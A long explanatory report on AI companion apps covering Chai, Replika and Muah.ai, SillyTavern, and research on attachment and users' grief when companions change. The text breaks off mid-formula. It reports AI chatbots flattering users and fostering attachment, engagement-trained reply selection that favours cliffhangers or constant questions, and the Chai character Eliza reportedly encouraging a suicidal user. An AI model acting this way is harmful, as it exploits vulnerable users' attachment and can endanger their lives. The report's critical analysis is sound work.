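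The character is also more secure than one that depends on a subscription. A company can replace its model overnight, and such changes drove some users away from Replika. A downloaded model file doesn't change, and its maker can't remove it from a user's computer. If the user backs up the files and keeps a machine that can run them, Ines can keep talking the same way for decades. The user can also decide how she talks. Tom could add a line telling her to ask after his friends, or to send him to bed at eleven, without wondering whether it would hurt anyone's revenue.

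This is a strong answer to the dangers that come from a seller's power, but a weaker one to attachment itself, because the model still has tendencies from its training. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) measured some of these with a benchmark that tests how a model answers people who treat it as a companion. The researchers work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models.

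The researchers began with 698 Reddit posts that mentioned a companion and selected 53 detailed accounts of life with a chatbot. From these they derived a list of behaviours, such as giving the chatbot a name, preferring it to people or using it in place of therapy. Three open-weight models then each wrote four messages for each of 31 behaviours. The researchers discarded four poor messages, leaving 368.

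Four models each answered every message once. Two were open-weight, Google's Gemma-3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, and two were closed, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Another open-weight model, Qwen-3, rated the answers for four traits that encourage companionship: flattery or easy agreement, human-like claims, attempts to prolong the conversation, and placing AI above human company. It also rated them for four traits that set limits: directing the user to other people, admitting a lack of professional expertise, explaining that the chatbot is a program, and refusing a human role.

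All four models encouraged companionship more than they set limits. Gemma-3 encouraged it most and Phi-4 least, both of which anyone can download. When a user said that only the chatbot truly understood them, Gemma-3 replied that this "really brightens my day", but added that it was speaking loosely. Phi-4 answered kindly and mentioned professional counsellors. Placing AI above human company was the rarest of the four encouraging traits. For people choosing a model to run at home, the specific model can matter more than whether it is open or closed.

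Kaffee and colleagues also conclude that models set fewer limits just when users are most vulnerable. Their breakdown supports this more for some models than others. Claude and Gemma-3 set about equally few limits for users who disclosed loneliness, grief or mental distress, while o3-mini and Phi-4 set more. They attribute the encouraging traits to training models to follow instructions, but they didn't test versions without that training, so this is a reasonable guess.

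The benchmark is limited because it relied on one judge and one answer per message. It also counts some follow-up questions as attempts to prolong the conversation, though a considerate friend asks them too. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) used the same measures with three judges, who all gave different ratings in only about 1.57% of cases. This is reassuring, but it isn't a demanding test of agreement. Judges choosing at random among three ratings would all differ only 22% of the time, and the 1.57% doesn't include cases where two judges outvoted the third.

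More importantly, INTIMA tested the models without a character card. A card that describes a devoted girlfriend and forbids her to mention being an AI would probably remove many of the limits in Phi-4's replies, while a card like Tom's might add some. The benchmark measures what models write, not how it affects readers. It does show that a companion can encourage attachment even when no subscription depends on it. Companies with their own commercial aims trained all four models, and a user who downloads one gets the results of that training.

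### Nobody else in the room

SillyTavern's documentation covers voices, animated faces, automatic translation and an add-on for playing old console games inside a chat. Its index lists no page on age checks or on help for users in crisis. The omission is understandable because SillyTavern is a general front end that people also use for fiction and games, and because users can edit the code and could easily remove any such check. The main barriers for a teenager are the need for a powerful computer, which AI Horde removes, and what the developers call a steep learning curve.

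The privacy that makes a local companion attractive is a drawback when the user is in danger. If Tom writes to Ines about suicide, no company can notice, show him a helpline or alter her next reply. He could install a filter himself, but people rarely prepare for their own crisis, and he could switch it off when he most needed it. A commercial service at least has someone who could be responsible for this, whether or not it does this well. California's companion chatbot law puts its duties on the operator who makes a chatbot available to users, which hardly works when the operator and the user are the same person.

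## Chai: an open model selected to keep users talking

Chai, a commercial companion app, started with GPT-J, the free open-weight model behind Pygmalion 6B. In a January 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU* ("DAU" means daily active users), founder William Beauchamp recalls that Chai and the early hobbyist programs both used it. Beauchamp, a former algorithmic trader, first built bots that offered news and recipes, but nobody used them. Then his sister made a therapist bot, and by the next day about 20 people were spending an average of 20 minutes with it. Chai soon let users create their own characters from a name, a picture and a prompt.

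SillyTavern's users do much the same, but Chai also had a record of how a very large number of conversations went and used it to decide which replies people would see. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The paper comes from the company and openly states the aim of making chatbots so engaging that users stay longer and come back. It reads like an unfinished draft, with an "X" in place of several figures. It reports that the app has millions of daily users, although Chai's own timeline lists 500,000 for October 2023, seven months later.

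### How behaviour became labels

A reward model learns from examples of good and bad replies. Paying people to judge tens of thousands of replies is slow and expensive, so Irvine and colleagues inferred the judgments from what users did. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept writing, and as a failure if the user pressed the button for a different version. The app also prompted users to rate about 5% of replies from one to four stars.

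The researchers call the results pseudo-labels, because nobody has actually judged most of the replies. For a conversation with *N* replies, the label of reply number *i* is

*y*ᵢ = 1 if *N* − *i* ≥ *K*, and 0 otherwise,

where *K* is the number of further messages the user must send for the reply to count as engaging. With *K* = 2 and ten replies, the first eight get a 1 and the last two get a 0. This is a crude rule. Tom might stop writing to Ines, the invented ferry captain, because she bored him, because his bus came, or because she had calmed him down and he could sleep. Her last two replies get a 0 in every case.

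Such labels cost almost nothing, and the company collected 50 million partial conversations, which it later published in anonymised form. Irvine and colleagues built a small reward model by training GPT-2, an older language model with as few as 124 million parameters, to read the end of a conversation and estimate the probability that the latest reply would earn a 1.

### Choosing one reply out of four

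The reward model doesn't write anything. GPT-J, which Chai had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland, writes *N* different replies to the same message. The app scores each of them and sends only the best:

reply sent = arg max *R*(*r*ⱼ), for *j* = 1, 2, …, *N*.

Here *R*(*r*ⱼ) is the estimated probability that candidate *r*ⱼ will earn a 1, given the conversation so far, and "arg max" means the candidate with the highest score. Chai normally used *N* = 4.

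Suppose Tom writes to Ines at half past eleven, the night before his driving test, that he can't stop worrying. The model writes four replies. The scores below are invented to show how reward models trained for different goals might rate them. The last column is the product of the other two, which assumes the two events are independent. A real reward model would learn the combined probability directly.

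| Candidate reply | Tom sends two more messages | Tom doesn't ask for another version | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go to bed. Examiners like people who are awake." | 0.30 | **0.97** | 0.29 |
| "You'll be fine." | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| "There's something I never told you about my own exam." | **0.90** | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| "I hit a pier in front of my examiner. What's the worst you could do?" | 0.86 | 0.95 | **0.82** |

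The app sends the cliffhanger if its goal is to continue the conversation, but tells him to go to bed if its goal is to avoid complaints, since he won't ask for a better reply once he is asleep. Combining the two goals favours the reply about the pier. If a designer wrote a cliffhanger to stop customers leaving, it would count as a dark pattern, but here the selection process can produce one without anyone planning it.

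Generating four candidate replies takes about four times as much computing as generating one, so each reply costs a subscription business roughly four times as much. The app also has to wait until all the candidates are complete, so Chai shows a whole reply at once instead of word by word. Irvine and colleagues found that an extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, and that choosing from 16 candidates instead of four lengthened them by nearly 14%. They kept to four as a compromise.

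### What the live tests found

Chai tested the reward model on its customers through A/B tests, in which a company divides users at random, gives each group a different version and compares what they do. The comparison group talked to the same GPT-J model without the reward model. The short tests ran for at least twelve hours and measured mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in one conversation. The longer tests followed at least 10,000 new users in each group for thirty days and measured retention.

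The abstract reports that conversations became up to 70% longer and that retention rose by more than 30%. The body of the paper supports the retention figure, but it reports a gain in conversation length of at most 54%. About 17 percentage points of that gain came from replacing Chai's own version of GPT-J with Pygmalion, and about 37 came from the reward model. In another test, a reward model that predicted only whether the conversation would continue increased conversation length by 51%.

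The abstract also implies that the longer conversations produced the better retention. The thirty-day test makes this doubtful:

| What the reward model predicted | Gain in conversation length | Gain in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another version | 3.6% | 24.7% |
| Both | 16.8% | 30.3% |

These gains are relative. If 100 of 1,000 new users would have been active on day 30 without the reward model, about 130 would have been active with the best version.

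The version that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. The retention figures have margins of about ±4.5 points, so the gap between the second and third versions could be chance, but the gap between the first and second is less likely to be. Perhaps cliffhangers keep people talking for an evening, but people are more likely to return the next week if they don't have to correct the replies. This is a guess, because all three versions cut requests for another reply by a similar amount, about 8%. The result still matters because subscription income depends more on users staying than on how long they talk.

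The star ratings were the most direct measure of what users thought of a reply, but training on them had much less effect. Training on whether a reply got at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 10%, and training on whether it got four stars lengthened them by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Users gave 84% of rated replies the full four stars, so the ratings may have contained too little information.

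Adding training data lengthened conversations more than enlarging the reward model did. Ten times as many training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times as large added about 5. This favours companies that already have large audiences. Beauchamp calls Chai "feedback rich", in contrast to companies rich in processors.

### Three small models against a large one

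Chai's users also complained that the app was less intelligent than its better-funded competitors. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, tried to close the gap cheaply. They took Pygmalion 6B, a 6-billion-parameter model of Chai's own and the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. For each new message, the app picked one of the three at random, with equal chances, and let it write the reply. The probability of any given reply is therefore the average of the probabilities under the three models:

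*P*(reply) = [*P*₁(reply) + *P*₂(reply) + *P*₃(reply)] / 3.

Each model receives the whole conversation, including the other two models' replies, so a joke from one can affect the tone of the next model's reply. Beauchamp gives the example of a clever model and a funny one. If each writes half the replies, the character seems both clever and funny to the user.

Lu and colleagues compared the mixture with GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model which they say has 175 billion parameters. On the twentieth day, users of the mixture were spending more time on the app than users of GPT-3.5, and more of them were still using it. When used alone, each of the three small models had kept users on the app for less time than GPT-3.5. The mixture needed about a twentieth of GPT-3.5's computation because only one of the small models runs for each reply.

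The result is impressive but supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. All three small models had additional training on conversations, and a reward model chose among their candidate replies. The paper mentions neither for GPT-3.5, so it compares a mixture that Chai had tuned for its own users with a general model that it apparently hadn't. The reported group sizes are also inconsistent, with at least 10,000 users in the text and 5,000 under one of the charts. Used by itself, Vicuna lost users more slowly than the mixture did, though from a lower starting point, and the researchers estimate that it would have needed about a year to catch up.

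Developers have long since replaced GPT-J and GPT-3.5 with better models, so neither paper shows what current models can do, though the methods have lasted longer than the models.

### What Chai does and earns now

According to Chai Research's timeline, the company began training the language model as well as filtering its replies in May 2023, to "decrease the probability a chat session ends". The company says two later training methods raised engagement by 20% and 15%. It also says that in December 2025 it added models with 235 billion parameters, and both screen time and revenue rose by 25%.

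By January 2025 the app was generating 16 candidates for each reply. Beauchamp said the simplest reward model of this kind predicts whether the user will respond, so the idea from 2023 was still in use. The company used to wait thirty days to compare models by retention, but it now shows each new one to about 5,000 users and ranks it by their preferences within about three hours. According to Simplify's *Chai Research*, a company profile, Chai announced in June 2026 that further training had raised day-30 retention by another 4%. It had tested versions of DeepSeek-V4, Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and Gemma-4, so it still builds on models that other developers release.

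Chai says its annual recurring revenue, which is what its subscriptions would bring in over a year at the current rate, grew from $20 million at the start of 2025 to $58 million at the end (CHAI, 2026). By July 2026, it was reporting more than $100 million a year with a staff of about 15 (CHAI, 2026). These figures come from the company's own press releases.

Simplify's profile also lists about a billion messages a day and annual recurring revenue of $80 million in the first quarter of 2026. That is roughly a fiftieth of a cent per message to cover computing and all other costs. With so little revenue per message, saving money on each reply matters a great deal, which helps explain why Chai preferred several small models to one large one.

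The 2023 paper reports a spike in conversations of exactly 70 messages, the daily limit for free users. Users who wanted to continue past the limit could pay, which suggests how engagement turned into income. By Beauchamp's rough figures for 2025, a typical session lasted 90 minutes and included about 150 messages, more than twice the old free allowance. Chowdhry (2025), in *CHAI*, adds that the company aims its advertising at highly engaged users with a high lifetime value, meaning people likely to pay for a long time.

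### Do people return to what they value?

Beauchamp defends the approach by arguing that users aren't fools. Someone bored with Chai can open Character.AI the same day, so "what keeps them on the app is the experience". He says that people speak very positively about the characters, and that some say the characters helped them through depression or an eating disorder. Irvine and colleagues similarly assume that a longer conversation is a sign that the user enjoys it.

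This argument has some merit. People chat with these characters by choice, and most apps that annoy their users lose them. Someone awake and miserable at three in the morning may want a long conversation. Being able to switch easily also limits how bad a companion can be, though less so for users who have grown attached to one character.

The main objection is that time spent on an app doesn't show that people valued it, since they may regret it afterwards. Beauchamp himself describes swiping through engaging TikTok videos and then feeling that he has wasted 40 minutes. He thinks conversation is different because the user takes part and so feels no remorse. That may be true, and Chai could have found out by asking users. Its tests randomly assigned tens of thousands of new users to different versions of the chatbot and followed them for a month. The researchers recorded whether people wrote,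 asked for new replies and came back, but they didn't measure wellbeing. A few questions about sleep, loneliness or regret at the end would have made this an unusually good experiment on companions.

Conversation length can't distinguish enjoyment from compulsion, because a user who is delighted by a reply and a user who wants to stop but can't will each send two more messages and produce the same label. The average also left out the longest conversations, where the distinction matters most. The researchers counted only conversations of up to 100 messages, which was statistically sensible because a few enormous ones would have dominated the average. On one day in October 2022, half of some 531,000 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The headline measure therefore couldn't register a change among the roughly 6,000 conversations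 of more than 500 messages.

Tests of this kind also affect which features Chai keeps. The company spent three months adding voices and removed them after a test showed no effect on its metrics. A reminder to take a break would do worse on such a test, because it would shorten conversations if it worked.

Beauchamp knows that a model's score can rise without the model getting better. He says he could make any model seem 20% funnier by training it to swear. According to the podcast directory VoiceRank, a sponsored interview with him and two engineers discusses a model that began ending every message with a question after being trained for engagement. The directory's summary is weak evidence, but this behaviour would be expected because people tend to answer questions. Other researchers have looked for more serious forms of the problem by training models on simulated user approval.

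### The death of a Belgian user

In March 2023, the month Irvine and colleagues released their paper, La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) reported the suicide of a Belgian man in his thirties, whom it called Pierre. He had talked intensively for six weeks with Eliza, a character on Chai, and his widow said that without those conversations he would still be alive. They had two young children. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man commits suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT*, whose headline names the wrong chatbot, reported that his troubles had begun about two years earlier, when he became extremely anxious about the climate.

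La Libre read the chat records, which his widow supplied. The Markup's *In AI We Don't Trust* (2023) summarises what they reportedly showed. Pierre came to believe that Eliza and artificial intelligence could solve the climate crisis. Towards the end, he suggested sacrificing himself if Eliza would take care of the planet. When he expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot encouraged him, writing, "We will live together, as one person, in paradise." *Belgian man's conversations with chatbot lead to suicide* cites La Libre's finding that Eliza "never contradicted" him, but says the chatbot suggested the sacrifice. The press reports don't settle who suggested it first. Mieke De Ketelaere, an AI expert who discussed the exchanges in La Libre's *Chatbot Eliza my analysis*, found the earliest ones fairly standard.

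Chai said afterwards that it was working to make the app safer. It had reason to do so regardless of what caused Pierre's death, because the app gave reporters from Motherboard, Vice's technology site, methods of suicide with very little prompting.

The widow's view deserves weight because she saw him every day, and Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven* reports that a psychiatrist shared it. The same article reports that she was worried about his state of mind before he started talking to Eliza. As with any single case, nobody can know whether he would have recovered without a chatbot.

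Even if the conversations did contribute, engagement training may not have been to blame. Eliza's agreement could have come from GPT-J, which continues whatever text it receives, or from the fine-tuning on novels, in which lovers sometimes promise to meet in paradise. The character's prompt may also have contributed. Chai's timeline dates the release of its four-candidate reward model to March 2023, and Pierre's six weeks of conversations ended before that month was over. The reward model may therefore have chosen few or none of Eliza's replies to him, although the company had tested it on some users earlier. The rejected candidates and their scores could show whether a more careful answer was rejected, but Chai hasn't published them.

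The app's later safeguards are better documented. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required Chai and three other companies to describe theirs for July to September 2025. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* lists Chai among the services that did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in a message. But it also says Chai reported that a separate model took over in such cases and gave "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". The regulator didn't test the apps, so the report doesn't resolve this contradiction.

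Chai also told eSafety that it used customers' conversations to fine-tune its models, after filtering out harmful material. It reported the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff working on safety and moderation, including engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on it. It had no robust age checks and took no action against users it found to be underage. Since March 2026 it has offered no free access in Australia.

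One of Chai's safeguards uses the method from 2023. The company reported that a reward model helps keep replies involving self-harm from reaching users. The step that picks the most engaging of 16 candidate replies can therefore also reject a dangerous one, if Chai has trained the reward model to recognise it and gives that judgment priority over the chance that the user will send another message.

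## Replika: a paid relationship that the seller could change

Replika, the single-companion app, is made by the American company Luka. Much like Chai, Luka began with a practical chatbot, which recommended restaurants. Co-founder Eugenia Kuyda traces Replika to the death of a friend in 2015. She then turned the friend's text messages into a chatbot that helped her remember their conversations. Luka released Replika in November 2017.

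The company counts more than 42 million registered Replika users, according to *Are Chatbots Better Partners?* (Ellerton, 2026). Most of them have probably stopped using the app, since *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of active users at 2.5 million.

### What subscribers bought

Basic conversation on Replika is free. According to De Freitas and colleagues, a subscription cost $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. It let customers set the relationship to friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, and it added features such as voice calls and virtual reality. Luka invited customers who chose the spouse setting to "exchange vows and roleplay married life". Subscribers also got erotic role-play, in which the companion flirted and exchanged sexual messages with them. About half of users were in a romantic relationship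 with their companion.

A lifetime subscription to Replika costs the same as fifteen monthly payments. A lifetime customer pays Luka once, and every later message adds to the company's computing bill. The customer can't put pressure on Luka by cancelling, because they have already paid.

Luka's marketing claimed that Replika "genuinely cares about you" (Laestadius, 2022, *Too human and not human enough*). By 2022 the app offered coaching on grief and difficult emotions, as well as role-play and flirting.

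### CakeChat and the models that followed

In RE-WORK's interview *Would you call Siri your friend?*, the head of Luka's AI team describes CakeChat as a part of Replika's technology that the company had recently made open source. Ecosyste.ms' *CakeChat* dates the project's GitHub page to 30 January 2018, two to three months after Replika's launch. CakeChat's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the code. Unlike SillyTavern's licence, it doesn't oblige a company to publish its changes.

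CakeChat is a back end that writes emotional replies. The description on SourceForge shows that it works in three stages. One neural network reads each message and turns it into a list of numbers. A second network reads those lists in order and condenses the conversation into a single list, the "thought vector". A third network writes the reply one word at a time, taking into account the thought vector *h*, the words it has already written and a label *e* for the desired emotion:

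*P*(reply) = *P*(*w*₁ | *h*, *e*) × *P*(*w*₂ | *w*₁, *h*, *e*) × … × *P*(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁, *h*, *e*).

Here *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the words of the reply. If a developer changes *e* from joy to sadness, the model answers the same conversation differently. The label *e* can also stand for a persona, so one model can play several characters.

Luka last changed CakeChat's code in May 2020 and has since archived it. By then the field was moving to large language models. Scientific American notes that sophisticated versions of these were not available when Replika launched. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) refers in its title to GPT-3, a closed OpenAI model. De Freitas and colleagues mention only a combination of approaches that includes large language models. Luka has also developed its own model, and the Italian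 authority examined how it used personal data to do so. A customer with a copy of CakeChat would therefore have had an early part of Replika's software, but not the companion they knew.

### February 2023

De Freitas and colleagues write that on 3 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data immediately. The authority cited reports that the app gave minors access to sexually inappropriate content. Luka had 20 days to comply with the authority's requirements or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue.

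Without warning its customers, Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play everywhere, not only in Italy. Companions that had returned their users' advances the day before now answered, "let's change the subject". Customers didn't know why this had happened or how long it would last. Some wrote on Reddit and Discord that they were "in crisis", and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

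Some free users, who had never had erotic role-play, also complained that their companion's personality had changed. PsyPost's *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children* describes interviews in which nearly all participants reported intense distress. A 62-year-old man compared the change to a partner suggesting they just be friends, and said, "It hurt for real." Many participants blamed the developers and saw the companion as a fellow victim.

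On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka let users return to the earlier version, including erotic role-play, but only if they had signed up before 1 February.

The authority had a serious reason to act, because children were using a product that sold sexual conversation. But the order, as De Freitas and colleagues describe it, did not require Luka to change the companions of adults in other countries, or to make the change without notice.

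### Measuring the reaction

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used two language models to classify their tone and emotion. The forums had about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before the update, and about 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day after it. Because total posting roughly quadrupled, the share of negative posts is a better measure of the change in tone than the number. That share rose from about a quarter to more than a third and stayed higher for nearly a month. Sadness, fear and anger all increased, as did mentions of refunds.

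The researchers checked whether this could be a seasonal pattern or the usual complaints about updates. The negative share rose by 11 percentage points around the removal, but fell by about one point between the same weeks of 2022 and by four around another Replika update in June 2023. These comparisons make coincidence unlikely, but neither shows how customers react when an ordinary app removes something they have paid for. People who were upset also had more reason to post than people who weren't.

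A separate survey helps with the first of these problems. About 120 users rated how they would feel about losing various things. On a 100-point scale of mourning, Replika averaged 64, a favourite brand 47 and a pet 75. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing Replika as by losing another favourite app, but they expected to grieve for it more.

In April and May, the researchers also surveyed 145 users who had noticed the removal. Of these, 88% regarded Replika as a partner, and 81% had since restored the old version. Participants rated statements such as "After the change, I mourned the loss of my original Replika" and "My Replika, after the change, was not the same Replika as before the change." The second statement measures identity discontinuity, the researchers' term for the sense that the companion has become somebody else. One participant wrote that the companion had been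 "basically lobotomized". Participants who scored ten points higher on identity discontinuity tended to score nearly seven points higher on mourning and more than five points higher on harm to mental health.

These participants were mostly committed customers whom the researchers found on Reddit, and they were recalling feelings from weeks earlier. The survey shows that the sense of a changed identity and the grief were correlated, but not which caused the other.

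### Which changes feel like a loss

To test for cause, De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments in which users of companion apps imagined an update. In one, 340 people imagined either that nothing had changed or that the companion had turned cold and no longer wanted to spend time with them. This difference explained about 61% of the variation in how much they expected to mourn, while whether they imagined having a free account or a lifetime subscription explained only about 1%.

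Another experiment tested Luka's remedy, the option to restore the old companion. The option reduced mourning after the companion turned cold, but mourning still averaged 39 out of 100, compared with 16 when people had the same option and the companion had not changed. This suggests that undoing an update only partly repairs the harm, although participants imagined having the option and did not actually get a companion back.

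Even improvements could feel like a loss. In a third experiment, 302 people rated one of three imagined updates:

| Imagined update | Sense that it is no longer the same companion (out of 100) | Mourning (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
| It understands language much better | 46 | 21 |
| It can talk to thousands more users at once and fall in love with more of them | 57 | 40 |

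De Freitas and colleagues explain this pattern using earlier psychology, which holds that people give more weight to moral character and personality than to memory or appearance when judging whether someone is still the same person. A companion may therefore still seem like itself after forgetting a birthday, but not after turning down affection. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) extends this idea, suggesting that users may perceive a loss when an update alters several of the traits by which they recognise the companion and they can't reconcile the changes with their picture of it.

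### What the company controls

A Replika customer is attached to a character whose behaviour, price and existence depend on Luka. Suppose that Tom pays for Ines, the invented ferry captain, through a similar service. Let *v* be what next month's conversations are worth to him, *L* what he would pay to avoid losing her, and *p* the price. He renews if

*v* + *L* > *p*.

If *v* is $12 and *L* is $15, he will pay $20 a month, but a new customer who valued the conversations equally would not. If the company switches to a cheaper model and *v* drops to $6, he will still renew, because *v* and *L* add up to $21. Much of *L* comes from the months he has spent talking to Ines, and the company can earn money from it without improving anything.

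This power has a limit. If a change convinces Tom that Ines has already gone, *L* disappears, and he has little reason to stay. This fits the Replika survey, in which people who felt more strongly that their companion's identity had changed were also more likely to consider asking for a refund. Raising the price or letting quality decline is probably safer for a seller than changing the character's affection. The protests also had some effect, since Luka restored earlier customers' companions within two months.

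Replika was an early case of a platform changing or ending its users' companions, which has since become common. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiled 30 such cases between February 2023 and May 2026. In 20 of them the platform gave no adequate notice, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations. The removal at Replika had both faults. Eight cases were complete closures. Soulmate, another companion app, gave its users about a week's warning, and many of them described the shutdown as a death.

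For 19 of the cases, the researchers analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. In simplified form, their model for a measure such as the share of posts expressing anxiety is

expected level on day *t* = *a* + *bt* + *c* + *D*(*θ* + *ψt*).

The terms *a* and *b* are the level and trend before the disruption, and *c* adjusts for changes in three unrelated forums. *D* is 0 before the disruption and 1 from the day it begins, so *θ* is the sudden jump and *ψ* is the change in trend afterwards. Across the cases, anxiety, stress, suicidal expression and the emotional intensity of grief-related language all jumped at the start.

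The averages probably overstate the effect of a typical update, because Do and colleagues included a case only if it had cut users off from a companion altogether or provoked a documented negative reaction. The results describe a forum's posts as a whole, so they can't show how many individuals became ill.

Safety or regulation was a reason in half of the 30 cases, so greed alone doesn't explain the conflict between companies and customers. A company may have good reason to change a companion, and waiting may endanger someone else. Users who run the model at home avoid such changes, but then there is no company that could step in to protect a child.

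### Users who credit Replika with helping them

The distress in 2023 is also a sign of how much some people valued their companions. Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika and found that they were lonelier than typical students but still felt they had a lot of social support. Many used it as a friend, a therapist and an "intellectual mirror" at once, and some called it both a machine and a human. Three per cent, or about 30 people, reported that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts.

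This deserves to be taken seriously, because even a few prevented suicides would matter more than many disappointing conversations. But the survey can't show that Replika prevented any. Suicidal thoughts often come and go, and someone who was talking to Replika when the thoughts stopped may credit the app. Maples and colleagues compared these 30 people with other Replika users, so the study can't show what would have happened without it. A survey of users also misses people who felt worse and left. To measure the effect, researchers would have to offer Replika to a random half of a group of students and follow everyone, with proper help available to anyone in danger.

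Studies with other designs have mixed results. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared Reddit users from companion forums such as r/Replika with users who weren't involved in them. Do and colleagues report that its interviewees described emotional validation and being able to rehearse social situations, while the comparison found increases in several kinds of distressed language among companion users. People may turn to a companion when their lives are getting worse, and this kind of comparison can only partly correct for that.

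The same qualities may make a companion app both beneficial and risky. *Feeling Vulnerable With My AI Companion* (Abboud, Pitardi and Marriott, 2026) draws on an analysis of 1,131 posts and a survey of 610 people. According to Кулецкая's summary in *Близость по запросу* (2026), users who found their companion more caring and responsive rated their own well-being higher but also worried more that they couldn't control the relationship. Laestadius, whose team studied nearly 600 Reddit posts by Replika users from 2017 to 2021, told Scientific American that validation at any hour carries "an incredible risk of dependency". In many of those posts, users also praised the app for making people feel less alone.

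### The Italian fine

The Italian authority fined Luka €5 million in a decision dated 10 April 2025. At Replika's listed price, that is roughly 80,000 yearly subscriptions. datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros* lists the articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, that Luka had broken:

| Article | What it requires of a company |
|---|---|
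| 5(1)(a) | Handle personal data lawfully, fairly and openly |
| 5(1)(c) | Use no more data than the purpose needs |
| 6 | Have a recognised legal basis, such as consent or a contract |
| 12 and 13 | Tell people clearly what happens to their data |
| 24 and 25(1) | Take suitable measures to comply, and build data protection into the product |

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million*, Replika's privacy policy referred vaguely to contracts, consent and legal authorisation without stating which one justified each use of data, including the development of Luka's language model. The data protection authority also found that Luka had no age checks until 2 February 2023, although it said minors were not allowed to use the app. Its newer checks still had several deficiencies.

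The European Data Protection Board records that the decision came with an order to comply. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *Replika's chatbot maker faces EUR5 million sanction by Italian DPA* that the authority opened another inquiry into the measures Luka had taken to reduce the risks of its AI system. It is unclear whether Luka appealed the fine or how that inquiry ended.

These duties protect customers' data and keep children out, but a company can comply with every article in the table and still rewrite an adult customer's companion without warning.

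### The complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission

On 28 January 2025, three American campaign groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate Luka. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) alleges deception in the marketing and design of Replika. The groups object that Luka's advertisements target vulnerable people with promises about the app. Encode, one of the three, says the advertisements promise a girlfriend and therapist who is always available and will cure loneliness and treat mental illness, and it describes the product as "engineered to exploit users for their time, money, and personal data".

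The complaint relies on a law against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The allegation about treatment is easier to test, because a company that promises to treat an illness needs evidence that its product does so, and a survey like the one by Maples and colleagues would not be enough. It is harder to bring a case to a regulator over whether a program "genuinely cares", although some lonely customers may take the words literally.

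A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Luka could reply that adults choose the app, can delete it at any time and often say it helps them. The groups could answer that the app's design encourages attachment, which makes leaving harder as it grows. The outcome would depend on how Replika behaves when a user hesitates to pay or tries to leave, which researchers have examined in audits of companion apps.

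Chow (2025) reported the complaint in TIME, in *AI App Replika Accused of Deceptive Marketing*. According to copies of the article on other sites, Replika did not respond to requests for comment. Desde Abajo's *Mi novia es una IA y me ha dejado* (2026) reports that the company says it has limited explicit romantic content and added warnings against emotional dependence. The article adds that users in the forums still have feelings for their companions.

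The FTC doesn't have to act on a complaint like this, and its investigations are normally confidential, so the complaint's current status is unclear. In September 2025 the FTC opened a broader inquiry into seven AI companies and their chatbots' effects on young people, a move the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) welcomed. That inquiry concerns children, so it wouldn't settle whether Luka misled the adults who paid for a partner.

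## Muah.ai: a small paid service, its free components and its data breach

Muah.ai apparently needed much less in-house engineering than Replika. The website offers "uncensored" AI girlfriends and boyfriends that chat with users by text and voice and exchange photos with them. eSafety's *Muah.AI* (2025), a guide page from the Australian regulator, names Harvard Han as the founder and Los Angeles as the base. Muah.ai sets a minimum age of 18, but it sells only through its own website, so the app stores' parental restrictions don't apply.

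The software directory Techraisal lists a free version of Muah.ai and three paid ones. About $10 a month buys unlimited chat, $50 buys better memory and voice features, and $100 buys phone calls and the longest memory. The $50 version is called "GPT4 VIP", which suggests that it uses a rented OpenAI model, though the name alone doesn't prove it.

### What it costs to run a small site

A small operator can run an open-weight model on its own servers or rent access to another company's model. Sacra's *Stack Ownership Shapes Character AI*, an analysis for investors, argues that renting makes a companion site easy to launch, because the operator only has to add characters, a chat page and looser moderation. But every long role-play session adds to the operator's costs, and the provider can suddenly change its prices or content rules.

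If a rented model costs *c* per reply and a server costs *G* a month, the server is cheaper once the site sends more than

*N* = *G* / *c*

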